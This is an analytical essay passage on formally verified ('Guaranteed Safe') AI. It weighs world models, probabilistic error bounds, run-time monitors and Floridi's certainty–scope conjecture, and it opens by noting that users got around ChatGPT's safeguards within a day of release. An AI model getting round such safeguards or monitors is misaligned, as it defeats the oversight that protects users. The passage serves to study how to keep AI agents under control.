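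They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in advanced AI, since users found ways around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, even though its developers had evaluated it for months. They also compare AI to bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of engineering later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison shows how valuable a theory can be, but bridge builders mainly had to calculate physical forces, whereas an AI agent's effects may depend on how people respond to it.

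Critics doubt that anyone can build adequate models of such effects. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Andrew Dickson, who argues that the proofs would apply only to severely simplified versions of the world. His example is the landing of the Perseverance rover, where formal checks covered the internal design of the landing software but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. He also doubts that engineers could measure the initial conditions in enough detail. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one kind of proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

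The response is that a model can be accurate without matching the world exactly, which no model does. For example, a model might allow any temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its value. If every real outcome falls within the range that the model allows, a proof for the whole range also holds in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. The verifier would check the system against every human behaviour in a broad set, without predicting which one will occur.

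A world model broad enough to be correct may be too broad to be useful. If it allows a person to do anything after reading a message, the verifier can't approve any message, and if it excludes some reactions, someone has to justify excluding them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible". Run-time monitoring would be useful even with a real guarantee, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, and a monitor can detect when observations stop matching it. The same commenter supports monitoring but goes too far in thinking that a real guarantee would make it pointless.

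The two sides also disagree about what the approach is meant to guarantee. Dickson says that its advocates hope to guarantee failure rates of zero, while Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can include probabilities of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an ε of 0.1 per cent, this lower bound is 99.4 per cent for a six-step refund but 61 per cent for a software task with 500 steps. Someone also has to estimate ε from evidence, which is hard for situations that have never occurred.

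A limited agent would be easier to certify over a shorter time horizon. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a version of the Simplex architecture in which the verifier checks only a few steps ahead. But some of an agent's actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that someone has already read.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a dangerous system only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while the verifier's model has to cover every plan that might do harm. The system's own knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can examine.

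Supporters hope that AI will help to build the models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model while also building a simpler symbolic version for a verifier to analyse. It cites research in which the error of such simplifications can be measured, but for open-ended agents the approach is still a proposal. The response to critics gives the example of a table-tennis robot whose simulator represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This simplification was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody had established a certified limit on its error.

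The response mentions existing applications in aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write formally verified software, though he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. The refund limit is therefore largely outside the dispute, which concerns agents whose effects depend on human behaviour, biology or other things that engineers can't yet model well.

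### Floridi's conjecture

Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, suggests that no amount of engineering can fully solve this problem. The conjecture is that every sufficiently expressive AI system *M* satisfies

*C*(*M*) × *S*(*M*) ≤ *k*,

where *k* is the same positive constant for all systems. The certainty *C*(*M*) is 1 minus the probability of error on the system's worst input, so a system that never makes a mistake has a certainty of 1. The scope *S*(*M*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the set of possible inputs plus that of the set of possible outputs. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that can produce something. If the conjecture is true, any system whose scope exceeds *k* must sometimes make mistakes.

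Floridi acknowledges that nobody has proved his formula, and he suspects it may turn out to be an empirical regularity rather than a theorem. The supporting evidence includes Brachman and Levesque's trade-off, Rice's theorem and results showing that no learning algorithm is best at every task. These fit the general idea, but none of them implies the formula. Floridi corrected errors that Alberto Messina found in an earlier version. Messina also suggested measuring scope with Shannon's information theory, which Floridi agrees would be more practical.

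The current formula is also flawed because, taken literally, it could give a refund agent a larger scope than a chatbot. A very short program can generate every text of up to a million characters, so this enormous set has a low Kolmogorov complexity. A list of 10,000 randomly assigned order numbers has a much higher complexity.

A program can have wide scope and still offer certainty. For example, a program that copies files can accept any file, and engineers can prove that its copies are exact. Floridi might exclude it as not "sufficiently expressive", but the paper doesn't define that term precisely. It may matter more that "an exact copy" has a complete definition, unlike "a good answer".

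Floridi recommends putting a small verified core inside a system whose other parts handle open-ended input. This advice is sound whether or not the conjecture is true, but the core may still depend on the parts around it. In Floridi's example, a car combines a verified braking controller with a neural network that interprets camera images. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the controller may not brake. The refund gateway's limits don't depend on the language model in this way.
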